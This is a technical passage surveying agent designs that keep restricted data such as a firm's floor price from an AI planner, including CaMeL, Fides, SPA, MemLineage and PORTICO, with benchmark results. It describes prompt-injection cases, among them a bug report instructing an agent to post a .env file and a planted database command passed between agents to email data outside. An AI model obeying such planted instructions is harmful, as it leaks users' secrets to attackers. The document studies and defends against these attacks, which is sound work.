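Influence on a decision may be harder to detect than the test results suggest. Xu and colleagues count a flow only if the output visibly reflects the input or the input determines something about the output, and their reference models had to judge this from the text. If the floor lowered a quotation from 4,500 to 4,300 euros, the reference models might mistake the result for an ordinary calculation from the cost of the work and record no flow. A method that also found none would then be scored as correct. Holtzman and West detected a secret's effect on a story only by comparing stories written with different secrets.

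Estimates are safer where a mistake does limited harm. A system can use them to choose which of several hundred messages a person should read, or to decide when it is worth asking the model to answer again without a restricted file. Only the second use keeps the guarantee, and it works only if the agent can do the job without the file.

If the firm wants the agent to use the floor price when it negotiates, even a perfect tracker would correctly mark every quotation as restricted. The firm then has to declassify each quotation and decide how much it may reveal about the floor. For example, it could let the agent choose only among eight fixed price steps, so that each quotation reveals at most three bits. Identifying the floor takes thirteen bits, so a customer would need at least five quotations.

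## Agent designs that keep restricted data away from the planning model

Under the join rule, everything an agent writes after reading the pricing file is restricted until someone clears the agent's context. Some designs avoid this by never giving the price to the planner, the model that plans the work. The planner handles only a reference to the price, such as a variable name. A separate program holds the value, inserts it where the plan calls for it and checks where it is being sent.

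Willison proposed an early version, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads text from outside. A second model reads that text but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send anything. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's Fides, both from 2025, build on this pattern.

### CaMeL: planning before any data arrives

Suppose the finance department asks the agent to fill in an internal approval form for the Brandt job, and the form has to state the floor price. Going by the description of CaMeL that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, the work would run like this:

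1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable and does not show it to the planner.
3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, it calls the second model, which returns a value in a format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
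5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) examines the tool, its arguments and their records. It then allows or denies the call.

The program might be:

```
text = read_file("secrets/pricing.md")
floor = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the minimum price in: {text}", Amount)
write_file("finance/brandt-approval.md", f"Minimum price: {floor}")
```

The planner wrote the word `floor` without receiving the figure 4,150. If only the finance department may read the price, and only that department can open the folder in the third line, a suitable policy allows the call. If the third line emailed the price to Brandt instead, the same policy would deny the call.

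Separating the two models would not be enough without the records. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that has the second model find Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him a message. Someone who can write in the channel cannot add a step to the program, but might get the second model to return the wrong address. A policy can block the message if the address came from an untrusted source.

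CaMeL also handles the manager's email, which no path rule covered. Its planner receives no tool results, so the price cannot reach it through an email or a search result, even an unlabelled one. Labels still matter when the program sends data out.

The planner does receive the user's request, because CaMeL treats it as trusted. If the salesperson types "don't go below 4,150", the planner receives the price. The second model also receives the price whenever the program uses that model to extract it. A firm that wants to keep the price from every outside provider would have to run the second model on its own hardware or extract the price with ordinary code.

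### The cost of planning in advance

A planner that never receives results has to write code for data it knows only from a description. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions. Even then, most failures occurred because the program was fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent that learns from Brandt's file that the customer wants delivery in two stages can then look up the rates for staged delivery, whereas a CaMeL program does so only if the planner anticipated the possibility.

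*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the agent's data. CaMeL completed 30.9 per cent of the tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Without protection, the same model completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks, and 41.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rerun allowed fewer retries than CaMeL's developers had, which probably lowered CaMeL's completion rate.

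CaMeL reduces task completion less when the agent uses a stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from industrial asset management, in which a main agent delegates work to four others. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL ran without any policies, so these losses came from the way it plans rather than from refused calls. Adding policies would probably lower the completion rate further.

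They also tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

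A model's resistance to attack does not address the pricing firm's problem, because a model that ignores every planted instruction still reads the floor price if that price is in its context.

### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all used the same gap between agents. In one demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had the second model summarise it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the main agent's program put the summary into the text of its instruction, which the notification agent's planner treated as a trusted request from its user. A command planted in the database therefore reached that planner, which added a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

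A rule against reading fails here even without an attacker. If the main agent's program sends another agent the instruction "Write to the manager that the minimum is {floor}", the interpreter replaces {floor} with 4,150, and the other agent's planner reads the number.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting each call between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the price can be passed only as a variable, which the receiving planner can use but not read. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter has the same flaw in handling untaken branches that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

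### Fides: hiding values during the work

Fides lets the planner work step by step, as an ordinary agent does, and hides only some of the results. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*:

1. A tool returns a result whose fields carry labels for who may read them and how far to trust them.
2. Fides compares each label with the label of the planner's context. If the field's label is more restrictive, Fides stores the value in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
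3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool. Fides fills in the value and checks the policy before making the call.
4. The planner can put a question about the variable to an isolated model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label.
5. The planner can also inspect a variable. This puts the value into its context and raises the context's label.

For secrecy, a value's label can list the people allowed to read it. When an agent combines two values, the result's label lists only the people allowed to read both. Fides allows a message if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

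The planner can require the isolated model's answer to take a fixed form, such as yes or no. Fides can record that form in the answer's label, so a policy can let the planner read a yes-or-no answer but block a sentence. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

They proved that this kind of tracking can prevent restricted data from being copied to where it should not go, a property called explicit secrecy. This property doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would block almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no comparable proof.

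The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The ordinary agent also tracked labels, but it could not hide anything from its planner.

| Agent | Workspace tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
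| Fides, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| Fides, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues found the benchmark had misjudged. The policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs. Hiding values let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on, because the planner's context stayed unrestricted for longer. Under these checks, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with o1, an early reasoning model. Costa and colleagues did not measure running costs, but each question to the isolated model adds a turn, which takes time and tokens.

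Some failures came from poor planning. In one Slack task, the planner requested a list of channels that it didn't need, and the result made its context untrusted. *APPA* (2026) describes a successor to Fides called Prudentia, which shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The planner can also choose between declaring some data trusted and asking a person for approval.

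### Inserting a price and judging it

Costa and colleagues define which tasks a planner can do without seeing the data. A task is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final answer, is correct whatever the data turns out to be:

solutions if the data is *d*₁ ∩ solutions if the data is *d*₂ ∩ … ≠ ∅

Filling in the approval form passes this test, because the same program works whether the floor price is 4,150 or 3,600 euros. Sending the manager a summary of the pricing file also passes, as long as the second model writes the summary, which the planner then forwards as a variable.

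Judging whether the floor price is fair fails the test because the right answer depends on the price. If the answer is "yes" at 3,600 and "no" at 4,150, a planner that cannot see the price cannot determine which is right, however capable it is. The second model could read the price, compare it with market rates and store its verdict in a variable, which the planner could email to the manager without reading it. But a model would then have read the price, and the firm would have to decide whether its rule allows that.

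The planner may also need to act on the verdict. In CaMeL, the program can contain a branch for each answer, and the interpreter follows the right one without passing the answer to the planner. In Fides, the planner can inspect a yes-or-no answer before continuing, which gives it one bit of information about the price. Thirteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would reveal the exact price.

The share of tasks that require the planner to see data varies with the type of work. Costa and colleagues put it at 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks, but about 43 per cent of the Slack and banking tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

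A planner may also guess from the data it can see instead of inspecting what is hidden. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transactions' descriptions but not their amounts, and the planner judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone. The pricing firm's planner could similarly estimate a hidden floor from past quotations it is allowed to read.

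Hiding the price from the planner does not stop the price from affecting the quotation. Suppose the planner adds this line to its program:

```
if quotation < floor: quotation = floor
```

The planner still doesn't know the floor, so its context satisfies the content reading. But the quotation now depends on the floor, which violates the influence reading. A firm that doesn't want the floor to lower its quotations at all has to keep it out of the calculation too.

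### Preventing disclosure and preventing reading

These systems are mostly meant to stop prompt injection rather than to prevent the model from reading data, so they restrict what untrusted text can trigger and what data can leave. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL and Fides as defences that track untrusted data. Costa and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot observe the model's inputs or outputs, so under their threat model a secret in the planner's context has not leaked.

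In the AgentDojo tests, Fides hid values from the planner only if they were untrusted. Confidential values could go into the context in full, and the policies then restricted where the agent could send them. The results therefore do not show how well Fides works when it has to hide confidential data from its planner.

Microsoft applied the same priorities in May 2026 when it added Fides, an experimental feature, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that handles bug reports, in which one report contains a hidden instruction to read the project's .env file and post its contents as a public comment. Fides lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private and blocks the comment.

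The passwords are now in the main model's context, though they have not become public. If an outside company provides that model, it has received them too. By default, the toolkit hides untrusted tool results from the main model. The walkthrough turns that setting off, but leaving it on would not keep out the .env file, because Fides labels the file as trusted.

A firm that used this toolkit to protect its pricing file would get much the same result. The file is private and trusted, so the planner could read it, but Fides would block the planner from sending the price to Brandt. That is enough only if Brandt is the one party who must not learn the price.

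Labelling may also fail. This version treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a price from such a tool could reach the planner and then be sent out. Developers can also have the toolkit ask a person to approve a blocked call instead of refusing it.

Some other two-model designs give the planner a shortened version of the content. In one defence that *ORBIT* (2026) tests, the second model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. A factual summary of the pricing file would probably include the price.

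Hu and colleagues let one agent read everything and send short hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. They limit the length of the hints because, in their experience, attacks on the strongest models need long passages of text. The limit does little to protect a four-digit price, which fits in a short hint.

### Treating the planner as a recipient

To enforce a rule against reading, the policy has to count the planner among the parties who might receive the data. The firm would leave the planner off the list of permitted readers for the pricing file and check every request to the planner against this condition:

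planner ∈ readers of item 1 ∩ readers of item 2 ∩ … ∩ readers of item *n*

Each request to the model contains everything in the planner's context. Fides checks policies only before tool calls, but Costa and colleagues note that the same mechanism could check these requests too. With that change, the planner could still call the inspection tool on the price, but Fides would block the next request to the model because it would contain the price.

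To stop the planner from reading restricted data, the rule for hiding values would also need a fixed limit that does not rise with what the planner has already read. Fides hides a value only if its label is more restrictive than the context's label. Once the planner has read one document restricted to the finance department, its context has the same label as that document, and the pricing file would no longer be hidden.

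Error messages can also leak restricted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent like CaMeL in which the second model reads private notes and the policy refuses to send its answer. Anyone who sees the refused request with its arguments may learn something about the notes, whereas the name of the refused tool reveals nothing about them. In the pricing firm's case, the planner is the observer to worry about. If the harness reports "refused: email to Brandt, 'Our minimum is 4,150'" and asks for a better plan, it has given the planner the price.

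One way to avoid this is to check the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a diagram of its possible steps and test the diagram against rules such as "never send money to a recipient from an untrusted source". If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the failing path and tries again. No tool has run at that point, so the description cannot contain the price. During the run, CaMeL still has to check the rules that depend on actual values.

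*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system that gives the planner no feedback. The planner writes one plan per request, using six kinds of step. SPA checks the labels through the whole plan, then runs it exactly as written. If anything fails, the request ends. SPA keeps results for later requests but shows the planner only a description of each one, such as "minimum price from the pricing file, an amount in euros". The planner can therefore use the stored price in a later plan without having read it.

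Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. On AgentDojo, turning on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent and successful attacks from 0.4 per cent to none. They also measured the effect of hiding stored results from the planner, using a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row. With the label checks off, SPA completed 65.9 per cent of tasks when the planner could read those results and 62.5 per cent when it could not. Turning on the label checks reduced this to 35.3 per cent, mainly because they prevented the agent from acting on untrusted data.

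Hiding stored values therefore caused a much smaller loss than enforcing trust. A firm that only wants to keep its price secret could relax the trust rules and might avoid most of the loss. But neither version gave the planner the results of the current request, so the comparison does not measure the loss from hiding those results.

### Placeholders

A few recent systems aim to keep data from the model, using methods much like Claude Code's credential masking. *AOHP* (2026) describes software that runs agents and replaces sensitive values with typed placeholders, such as one for a payment card or a home address, before the text enters the context. To use a value, the agent sends the placeholder to a trusted program, which can fill in a form or make a call with the real value. If the result is also sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder.

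*SlotGuard* (2026) replaces restricted values in the transcript just before it goes to the model's provider, then restores them on the user's machine when the response comes back. It substitutes an invented API key in the same format as the real one, because a bare word such as "API_KEY" would remove information that the model needs to write a valid command. An invented price would be riskier, since the agent might calculate with it.

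Placeholders work best for values that an agent only passes along. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial vault for access keys. The agent named the service it wanted, the vault supplied the key, and the call succeeded without the agent's code holding the key. The test used the researchers' own account and read-only requests.

The system also has to recognise a value before it can replace it. AOHP relies on developers to mark sensitive fields and otherwise applies detection rules. A payment card number has a recognisable format, but the 4,150 in the manager's email looks like any other amount. CaMeL and SPA would still keep it from the planner, because they withhold every tool result. A system that replaces only sensitive values would let it through unless someone had marked it.

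## Checking each item as the context is assembled

A harness could check where each item came from just before sending the context to the model. The model could then read ordinary material, and the harness would not have to hide every tool result from the planner. System reminders, summaries, memory notes and tool results all pass through context assembly, so a check there does not need a separate rule for each route.

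### The check as an algorithm

In this illustration, every item has a set of sources listing the files, messages and other originals its text came from. The harness runs the check on both old and new items before every model call.

```
for each item that could go into the context:
    if item.sources is empty or includes "unknown":
        quarantine the item
    else if the current rules deny any of item.sources:
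        leave the item out
    else:
        add the item to the context

output = model(context)
output.sources = all sources of all items in the context
```

The harness checks each item against the current rules, not the rules that applied when the item first entered the conversation. It also checks every source behind the item, so it leaves out a summary of ten files if the rules deny any one of them.

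The last line is the join rule with the names of sources in place of secrecy levels. A context that has passed the check contains nothing with a denied source on record, but the names become useful when someone adds a rule later. The harness can use them to find everything that came from a particular file, whereas a label such as "public" records how the firm classified the text at the time.

Without the test for an empty set, an unlabelled note would pass, because an item with no sources has no denied sources. *Conflux* (2026) describes a system that rechecks everyone who contributed to an agent's action just before the action runs, and its security proof explicitly assumes that the list of contributors is known and not empty.

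### Five items in the pricing example

Suppose the agent read the pricing file on Monday morning and the firm denied access at noon. On Friday, the salesperson asks for a new quotation for Brandt. Besides her request, the harness has five items that could go into the context.

| Item | Content | Recorded sources | Result | Useful material lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | rules on tax and wording, then the imported pricing file | instructions.md, secrets/pricing.md | left out | the rules on tax and wording |
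| Editor tab | the pricing file, open on her screen | secrets/pricing.md | left out | none |
| Compaction summary | "Brandt wants delivery in two stages. Never quote below 4,150." | customers/brandt.md, secrets/pricing.md | left out | the delivery arrangement |
| Memory note | "Brandt pays within 14 days" | unknown | quarantined | the payment record |
| Public price list | 5,000 euros for a standard job | price-list.md | kept | none |

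The floor price was in three of the five items, and the model receives none of those three. It therefore also lacks the tax rules, the delivery arrangement and the payment record, which were not secret. The agent may well produce a quotation with the wrong tax wording and a single delivery date.

Some of this loss is avoidable. If the harness stores the imported pricing file as a separate item, it can keep the rest of the instruction file. If the salesperson confirms the payment note, the harness can record her as its source and release it from quarantine. The summary is harder to keep, because the model wrote it from everything in its context and nobody can safely trace any one sentence to a single file.

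The check also depends on correct source records. The manager's email still passes, as does a draft into which the salesperson pasted the price, because no rule denies their recorded sources. A firm that wants to use this check to enforce the content reading still has to find the copies people made by hand.

### Keeping records of origin

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory system of the same name that keeps records of this kind. Each entry records who wrote it, which earlier entries it came from, and how strongly each of those influenced it, as a weight between 0 and 1. The writer signs the entry with a cryptographic key, so nobody can change its label afterwards without detection. Such protection seems rare. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records and no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source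 to action.

MemLineage defends against planted content. An attacker might place text in a web page so that the agent summarises it into memory and the summary triggers a payment weeks later. Before a sensitive action, a gate looks up the ancestry of the memories behind that action. It blocks the action if a chain of links leads back to an untrusted source and every link in that chain has a weight above a chosen threshold.

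Ouyang and Hou scripted three kinds of attack. All three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and the full MemLineage system stopped all three. Because the scripts fixed the agent's behaviour, these results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, planted text triggered the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

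The weights are a weak point because they can let a label fade as text is rewritten. In one setting, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30 per cent with each rewriting. By the fifth link it was about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3, so the final summary counted as trusted. Giving every source full weight, as the algorithm above does, is simpler and stops labels from fading, but they then spread to harmless text (over-tainting).

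MemLineage limits the damage from over-tainting by checking each argument of an action separately, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions for which the context held both trusted and untrusted material. A rule applied to the whole context blocked all 13. Checking the arguments let 9 go ahead, some with a trusted value in place of the attacker's, and still kept out every value the attacker had supplied.

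By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no recorded parents as trusted, which is the mistake the test for an empty set is meant to prevent. The attack succeeded when the scripted agent saved a note without declaring its untrusted source. A stricter setting stopped the attack, but also blocked actions based on a reminder the user had written directly, because the reminder had no parents either.

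Ouyang and Hou do not aim to provide secrecy. The model still receives untrusted entries, marked with a tag, and the gate applies only to the action. The firm could reuse the records to protect its price, but it would have to check them before the model call.

### The cost of enforcing labels

Motwani showed in simulated office work that notes without sources remain after the documents they came from are gone, and also measured the drawbacks of using sources. The same six models worked with no source labels on their notes, with labels they could see, and with labels that the harness enforced. Under enforcement, a note from an outside document could not trigger a payment or data transfer until the user confirmed it.

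The attack columns show the share of 150 planted items per model that later caused a wrong action. The other columns show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, in separate runs without an attacker.

| Model | Attacks, no labels | Attacks, labels shown | Attacks, labels enforced | Completed alone, no labels | Completed alone, labels shown | Completed alone, labels enforced |
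|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four of the models but far from enough for Llama, while enforcement worked for all six. The attacks on Llama that still succeeded under enforcement did so because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the success rate rose to 15 per cent. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against the visible labels.

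*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorisation, reports a similar result. In one group of tests, source labels in the prompt raised the share of runs that were both secure and successful from 6.2 to 49.6 per cent. A runtime check could block every unauthorised call in that group only if it tracked which content had caused each call.

Motwani's last column repeats 86 per cent because the agent relied on 15 facts from outside documents, and each required one exchange with the user the first time an action needed it. Those 15 exchanges equal 14 per cent of the 105 requests, which leaves 86 per cent. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses them.

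Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the careful models more because the harness merged the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same topic. The merged note became untrusted and later expired, so the model repeated its question. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. The version that enforced labels never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones. The pricing firm would need a similar rule for secrecy, or one merged note about Brandt could make all the agent's information about the customer restricted.

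Motwani's defence also targets planted content, and it lets the model read untrusted notes. Its function for withdrawing a source would also help with secrecy, but each label covers a whole session. If the agent noted Brandt's delivery date after opening the pricing file in the same session, withdrawing the file would delete the date too. Motwani did not measure this loss.

### Adding a rule after the agent has read the file

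Long-running agents seldom have a good way to withdraw permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it while an agent runs. When the firm denied the pricing file at noon on Monday, the harness should have done four things:

1. Stop or recheck work that began under the old rules.
2. Find every item whose sources include the pricing file.
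3. Delete each of these items, or rebuild it from permitted sources.
4. Start a new context from what remains.

Work in progress is easy to overlook. For example, a subagent that opened the file at 11:58 may deliver its report at 12:05. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system let such work finish, block its effects or move it to a new permission. A quotation the agent drafted before noon also needs another check before it goes out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem, in which an agent makes a lasting change based on a permission that is no longer valid.

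The harness finds the derived copies by following its records forward from the file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends repairing every descendant found this way, and checking copies, summaries and derived rules separately. Those records will not lead to the manager's email, so someone should also search for the figure, though that misses paraphrases.

To rebuild a summary, the harness can return to Monday's transcript, remove the pricing file's text and everything the model wrote after reading it, and have a model summarise the rest. The salesperson's later messages may also need checking, because she may have repeated a price the agent mentioned.

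Marking a copy as invalid is not enough if the memory system still returns it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, and asked nine models to act on what the systems returned. Two systems returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one, although they had marked it as revoked. One of the two does this only if a developer changes a default setting. In 43.1 per cent of 1,620 trials, the models then took the action that the new policy forbade. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 per cent, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model read them reduced the rate to zero.

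A filter that checks each item as the context is assembled needs a mark showing which items are no longer valid. When Shen and colleagues announced a policy change in ordinary text, three of the five systems never recorded that the old policy had ended, and the other two did so in only 4 and 6 of 9 scenarios. A firm should therefore withdraw a file through the harness's settings rather than by telling the agent about it.

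Deleting a passage requires a new context because the provider's stored values for later text may still encode that passage. Once an item is fully removed, the model does not have to ignore it. *RAMPART* (2026) reports a test in which the harness removed a tool's description before assembling the context, and the model neither called the tool nor mentioned its name.

If the harness runs the assembly check before every call, it keeps recorded copies out of the context even before anyone deletes them. Deleting the copies also keeps them from other programs that read the same memory, index or transcript without running the check.

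### Permissions that end by themselves

A firm often knows in advance that an agent needs a file for only part of a job. The PORTICO monitor handles this case by withdrawing the agent's access after one stage of the task. Santos-Grueiro describes a written contract for each task that lists the files available from the start, those the agent may request and the events that end a permission. When the monitor grants a request, it issues a handle, a reference that works for one file and one kind of use. When a listed event occurs, such as a passing test that the monitor itself started, the handle disappears from the agent's options and stops working. The model cannot prolong or end a permission by writing that a stage is complete.

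PORTICO can prevent writing as well as rereading. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to change a file using an old handle, PORTICO blocked every attempt. The same system without withdrawal allowed all six.

However, the agent completes fewer tasks under PORTICO. On a set of coding tasks, it finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In supplementary tests on real projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, compared with 42 of 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models did not request it again.

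PORTICO protects secrecy only in the sense of controlling access, because text the agent has already read stays in its context. If PORTICO were combined with the assembly check, the event that ends permission to read a file could also add that file to the denied sources. The harness would then leave out the file's text and its recorded copies from the next model call onwards.

### Excluding every other copy

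Researchers who test coding agents have to keep known answers, including any copies, away from the agent. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether memory of earlier tasks helps an agent fix software faults. The faults came from public projects whose real fixes are online. With unrestricted web access, the agent often looked up the fix and resolved 93.31 per cent of 344 tasks, compared with 73.16 per cent under a closed-book protocol.

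The protocol blocks many places where the answer might be:

- search engines, code-hosting sites and question-and-answer sites
- the project's version history, including the hidden folder that stores it
- other installed copies of the project on the same machine
- downloads of another version through the package installer
- the benchmark's own folders of tests and solutions

Chen and colleagues also switched off the agent's built-in memory. They screened the earlier tasks that supplied its experience, because some contained nearly the same fix under another name. Human reviewers excluded any task that revealed the solution.

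The agent could still install ordinary packages and run the project's tests. A program inspected each tool request, and the prompt repeated the restrictions. Because the program examines the text of commands, it probably misses some of the same things that deny rules miss, such as a script that builds a blocked address while it runs. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each restriction contributed to the 20-point drop.

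### Working out the price from permitted facts

The pricing example kept the public price list, which gives 5,000 euros for a standard job. Suppose the agent may also read the sales policy, which allows a maximum discount of 17 per cent. It can then calculate

5,000 × (1 − 0.17) = 4,150

without the pricing file or any copy of it. Both sources are permitted, so the result passes the assembly check.

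Whether this breaks the influence reading depends on how the firm sets its prices. If management chooses the floor and derives the discount from it, a floor of 3,600 would change the maximum discount to 28 per cent and so change the agent's calculation, which breaks the reading. If management sets the discount independently, the reading holds because changing the figure in the pricing file changes nothing the agent sees. The agent still knows the floor price in that case, because noninterference limits only what it can learn from the file, not whether it knows what the file contains.

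In database security, this is called the inference problem. A personnel database might block queries for individual salaries but allow queries for totals. Someone who queries a department's total pay, and then the total without one employee, can subtract to get that employee's salary, even though neither total reveals it alone.

The firm could adapt several partial remedies from database design. It could restrict one of the inputs, most sensibly the discount, since customers already know the list price. The agent would then have to ask how large a discount it may offer. The firm could also make the discount less precise. If the policy gives the limit only as between 15 and 20 per cent, the agent can work out only that the floor is between 4,000 and 4,250 euros.

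Another remedy is a rule against combinations, which keeps an item out of the context if its sources and those already present would together reveal the price. The source sets allow this rule to work even when the agent learned the discount in an earlier session and saved it in a note. But someone has to foresee each dangerous combination. Twenty permitted items have more than a million possible combinations, and a list of past quotations might reveal the approximate floor in a way the firm had not foreseen.

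### Facts the model learned in training

A model can also use information from training that is not in its context. The coding projects in MemDev-Bench are public, so some of the fixes may have been in the model's training data, and restricting its tools would not remove them. The 73.16 per cent may therefore still include some answers recalled from training. An instruction to ignore this information does not reliably prevent its use, as the forecasting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues showed.

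Records of origin do not help either. Ouyang and Hou assume that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are trustworthy. If someone had tampered with them, the model could write a memory entry whose content came from none of its recorded parents, and the records would not show the problem.

In principle, the algorithm could treat the model as one more item:

output.sources = sources of the context ∪ sources of the model's training data

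Developers of large models rarely publish a full list of their training data, so the sources would include "unknown" and the harness would have to refuse every call unless the firm made an exception for the model. The exception carries a small risk for an unpublished floor price and a larger one for a price that once appeared on a public web page.

The exception would be a mistake if the firm had trained a model on its own documents, including the pricing file. Every answer from that model could then depend on the floor price, even with an empty context. Deleting the pricing file would not change the trained model, so the firm would have to retrain it without the file or use a different model.
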